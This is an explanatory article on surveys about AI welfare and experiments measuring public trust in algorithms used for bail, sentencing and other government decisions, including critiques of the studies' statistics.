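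The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In 2024, a similar share of the public, 66 per cent, wanted immediate regulation of AI systems with subjective experience. The 2024 answers may therefore reflect a general wish for AI regulation more than any view about such systems.

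### The dispute over precaution

These attitudes are relevant to a dispute about whether companies should already be working on AI welfare. The philosopher Robert Long, Sebo, Chalmers and others argued in 2024 that if there is a realistic possibility that an AI system has subjective experience, people should consider the risks to its welfare and reduce them. Two of the survey's nine authors, Sebo and Chalmers, had therefore taken a side. Dreksler and colleagues quote Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, who took the opposite view in 2025 and called AI welfare research "premature, and frankly dangerous".

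Respondents required more confidence that an AI system has subjective experience than the precautionary argument does. Suppose experts agreed that a particular system had a 30 per cent chance of subjective experience. That is surely a realistic possibility, and Long and his co-authors would want the system's developer to act. The typical respondent would need more than twice that confidence before giving the system any moral consideration. Supporters of the precautionary argument therefore can't assume that most people already accept it, though this doesn't make the argument wrong, since it concerns what people ought to do.

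The results do not clearly favour Suleyman either. Whether the research is premature depends partly on how long it would take. Someone who accepted the researchers' median forecasts, 1 per cent for 2024 and 25 per cent for 2034, might see no urgency, or might conclude that ten years was barely enough time to prepare.

The charge of danger is harder to assess from opinion data. Dreksler and colleagues agree that wrongly attributing experience to AI systems carries risks, including misplaced attachment and misdirected resources, but they also see risks in wrongly denying it. They did not ask whether companies should fund welfare research or whether such research would encourage people to believe that chatbots have feelings. Their experiment came closest, with respondents turning against a company that had done nothing to prevent its model's suffering.

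## Experiments on public trust in government algorithms

Before he worked on the AI survey, Waggoner spent several years studying whether people trust policy algorithms, which are computer-based predictions or scores that inform government decisions. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial program that rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts in at least four US states have used it in bail hearings and sentencing, and critics say it is racially biased.

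Waggoner did most of this work with Ryan Kennedy, also his co-author on the Mechanical Turk research. People's stated trust in a computer system often has little to do with whether they use it, so in several experiments the two measured trust by behaviour. Participants made an estimate, saw advice attributed to an algorithm or a human source, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers chose at random which source to name, and the advice didn't depend on that choice, so any reliable difference in how far participants moved their estimates came from the label.

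The usual measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

weight on advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a person first estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending at 40 per cent, sees advice of 70 per cent and revises the estimate to 55. The person has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

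Some papers also report the distance between the revised estimate and the advice, which is 15 points in this example. A person who starts at 65 and doesn't move has a weight of 0 but a distance of only 5, so distance can make someone who didn't follow the advice look trusting. Weight is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, and because the formula ignores direction, a person who moves away from the advice, from 40 to 25, also scores 0.5.

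### Predicting reoffending

In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2019, published in a journal in 2022), Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward asked people to forecast political events and predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Participants trusted algorithms quite a lot compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or when the researchers told them that humans were just as good at the task.

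For the reoffending task, a national sample read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another crime within two years. The advice came from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of ordinary people. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues later gave a very similar task to 1,019 people who had worked in law or policing, and compared the two sets of results in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (2025).

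| Result | National sample | Legal professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving the advice less than half weight | 72% | 79% |
| Extra weight for the judge over the survey | 7% | 12% |
| Extra weight for the algorithm over the judge | 6% | 6% |
| Distance from the survey's advice, compared with the judge's | 3.5 points further | 6 points further |
| Distance from the algorithm's advice, compared with the judge's | 2 points closer | 1 point closer (not significant) |

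Most people in both groups stayed nearer to their own first estimate than to the advice, and the source of the advice made only a small difference. If the 6 per cent difference means 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, a person who starts 30 points away from the advice moves about 2 points further toward it when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a judge. This is good evidence that people did not shun the algorithm, but a 2-point difference would rarely change the outcome of a case.

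The legal sample was mainly lawyers, law students, paralegals and police. Fewer than 30 were judges, so the results provide little evidence about the people who set bail. Respondents' comments about algorithms often didn't match their behavior. One commented that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed their forecasts to match the algorithm's.

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues ran two more experiments with the same people. In one, respondents imagined being a judge deciding whether to grant a search warrant. Support for the warrant was about 5 per cent higher when facial recognition software had identified the suspect than when an anonymous informant had. Support was about the same whether the software or an eyewitness had made the identification.

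In the other, respondents sentenced a defendant who had admitted conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, but an adviser recommended two. Respondents chose sentences closer to two years when the adviser was a prosecutor or a probation officer than when it was a judge or an algorithm. Prosecutors may be especially persuasive when they ask for leniency because they usually seek harsher sentences. The authors also suggest that people may trust an algorithm to predict someone's behavior but not to decide their prison sentence.

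### Personality and advice

In *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner and Kennedy (2022) looked for traits that make people more willing to take an algorithm's advice. They paid 395 Mechanical Turk workers $2 each to answer personality questions and do the reoffending task for eight defendants. Two questions measured each of four traits: need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking), need to evaluate (a tendency to form and keep one's own opinions), agreeableness and openness to experience. The advice came from an algorithm, a judge or the average of 300 other workers. The paper reports both weight and distance.

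The clearest result was for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking hard. With each extra point on its five-point scale, the weight people gave to the other workers' advice fell by 0.047, and the weight they gave to the algorithm's rose by 0.046. The weight they gave to the judge's advice hardly changed. The evidence that people with a higher need for cognition favoured the algorithm over the judge is weaker, because the difference between those two estimates is less than twice the standard error of either one.

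Each extra point of agreeableness brought people's final forecasts 2.2 percentage points closer to the judge's advice, relative to the crowd's advice. There was no such pattern for the algorithm's advice.

Testing four traits with two advisers and two measures gives 16 chances to find a link. Multiplying each p-value by 16 to allow for this gives about 0.002 for the link between need for cognition and weight on the algorithm's advice, but raises the p-value for the link between agreeableness and the judge from about 0.01 to 0.18. The need-for-cognition result is fairly strong for a single study, while the agreeableness result is only tentative and needs further study.

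All four traits also appeared to predict general trust in automation, which Waggoner and Kennedy measured with eight survey questions. Their analysis makes these links look more certain than they are because it repeats each person's single trust score for every defendant that person assessed, turning 395 people into as many as 3,022 observations. Eight copies of a score contain no more information than one, so the standard errors should be roughly √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large. After that rough adjustment, the links with agreeableness and openness could easily be due to chance. People with a high need for cognition would still be more trusting, and those with a high need to evaluate would still be less trusting, though only just significantly.

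### What people want in an algorithm

Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, studied what makes an algorithm seem trustworthy. They suspected that people treat large amounts of data as a sign of quality. In January 2019, they ran a study with 661 Mechanical Turk workers, this time measuring preferences between designs rather than advice-taking.

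Their main test was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of something at once to see which ones people care about. Respondents saw two designs for an algorithm to help judges with sentencing and picked the one they preferred. The designs varied at random in six ways:

- how many past defendants' records the algorithm had learned from (1,000 to 1,000,000)
- how many facts about each defendant it used (from 2 up to 137)
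- what role humans had
- who designed it
- where the data came from
- how open its code was

Because the features vary independently, researchers can isolate the effect of each one. If people pick designs with a million records more than half the time, whatever else those designs include, the million records must make a design more attractive.

The number of records and the number of facts had the largest effects. Within those two features, only the highest values (137 facts, and 500,000 or a million records) were chosen more than half the time. Respondents also favoured open code and a human role in the final decision. When they ranked the six features directly, more than 200 put the size of the data first, more than for any other feature but well short of half.

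Waggoner and colleagues call this a "big-data-effect" and describe it as a mental shortcut. The shortcut may be sensible, since respondents had no information about accuracy and an algorithm usually does learn better from a million cases than from a thousand. The preference for 137 facts is harder to defend, because Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that an algorithm using two facts predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did with 137. The designs varied the numbers and never used "big data" as a label, so the experiment can't show that the phrase itself persuades people.

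A final test produced little evidence about which features of an algorithm matter most to people. Respondents had 15 seconds to click on boxes that revealed the features, on the theory that they would open the most important ones first. Only 231 people completed it, giving 432 evaluations. The box about the human role got about ten more first clicks than the others, which could easily be luck, since random clicking would give each of the six boxes about 72.

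Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward also ran a conjoint experiment and concluded that the public cared little about several features that worry scholars. However, participants in the other experiment preferred open code, which suggests that the public does care about some such features.

### Blame when a decision goes wrong

Some legal scholars worry that officials will follow algorithms to protect themselves. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score may be blamed if that person commits another crime, while a judge who follows the score can say they relied on the software. Albright's research on bail in Kentucky suggests that judges may think this way. In borderline cases, an algorithm's lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely.

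In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public assigns blame this way. In their preregistered experiments, respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend probation and the judge agrees, or they recommend prison and the judge overrules them. Respondents rated how much the judge was to blame, from 1 to 10.

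The first experiment combined samples of 923 and 1,842 people, both chosen to resemble the US population. A judge who followed the algorithm received 9 per cent more blame than a judge who decided alone (about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale), and one who overruled it received 6 per cent more (about 0.5 points). The difference between following and overruling was not significant, and an algorithm's advice had about the same effect as a probation officer's. The advice did not affect whether people would vote for the judge.

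In a second experiment with 1,423 people, neither following nor overruling the algorithm significantly changed how much blame the judge received. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that an algorithm does not protect a judge from blame, but they are not good evidence that following one increases the blame.

Respondents disagreed somewhat in ways the averages did not show. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33 per cent more blame than those who trusted experts least. Others seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had avoided the job of judging. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about 66 per cent of the extra blame for following it, but that percentage is not very informative because the extra blame in this experiment was too small to distinguish from zero.

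The scenario covers only one kind of mistake. The authors could not test blame for jailing someone unnecessarily, since nobody can know what that person would have done if free. The results also don't rule out the scholars' worry about judges' behaviour, because judges who wrongly expect more blame for overruling an algorithm would still have a reason to follow it.

### Algorithm aversion

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm instead of a human forecaster after watching it make forecasts, mistakes included, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They called this algorithm aversion. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments, reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came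 from a person.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that the experiments put people in different situations. Dietvorst and his co-authors showed participants the algorithm's errors, while participants in the reoffending task saw advice without learning whether it was right. An algorithm may start with a good reputation and lose it more quickly than a person would. If so, the reoffending experiments apply better to a court's first weeks with a new tool than to the months after a widely reported failure.

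Participants in the reoffending experiments also made the final decision themselves, while those in the 2015 experiments had to commit to either the algorithm or the human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. A judge who treats a risk score as one piece of advice can adjust it in the same way.

Whether people seem averse to an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice little weight may give a judge's advice even less. The 72 per cent of the national sample who gave advice less than half weight were mostly showing confidence in their own judgement.

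How researchers describe the adviser may also matter. In preliminary work reported in *Do people like algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch found that people split about evenly between an algorithm and a human when they knew nothing about either. Briefly describing the algorithm's data produced a large shift towards it, while briefly describing the human's experience produced a moderate shift towards the human. The legal professionals read that their algorithm drew on thousands of past defendants' records and that their judge had more than ten years' experience, so part of the algorithm's small lead may come from those descriptions.

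Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, found that forecasting advice changed people's estimates equally whether it came from a human expert, an algorithm or a combination of the two. When asked which they preferred, people chose the combination. According to Ozer and colleagues, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward had also found that people trusted an expert and a computer together more than either alone.

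### How views of government AI change

People can take an algorithm's advice without wanting the government to use one. In *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, Raviv (2025) ran experiments in a national US survey and found that respondents were more accepting of algorithms for decisions designed to assist people. Algorithms that predict reoffending are harder for the public to accept, since a high score can keep someone in jail.

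Johnson and Zhang studied what parents thought of using algorithms to decide which pupils get scarce tutoring, compared with methods such as professional judgement, fixed rules or a lottery. Liberal parents were among those who liked the impersonal logic of algorithms. After parents read about algorithmic bias, those it would most directly disadvantage were the most opposed to using algorithms.

Personal experience seems to matter less than information. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, about 1,500 American workers on Mechanical Turk learned that either an algorithm or a staff member had assigned them a better-paid or worse-paid task. Workers assigned tasks by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. Several days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, they were no more or less supportive of AI in public policy than the others.

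Each worker rated eight expert comments that were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about it, or about fashion. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Even initially sceptical workers became more favourable after reading positive comments. Only 15 per cent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which had been released less than three months before the experiment began, so views may be harder to shift now that more people know the technology.

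The comments had little effect on views about using algorithms to grant parole, where support was already among the lowest. Participants in the reoffending experiments were willing to take an algorithm's advice, but they could overrule it whenever they liked. The workers were instead considering algorithms that would replace human officials.
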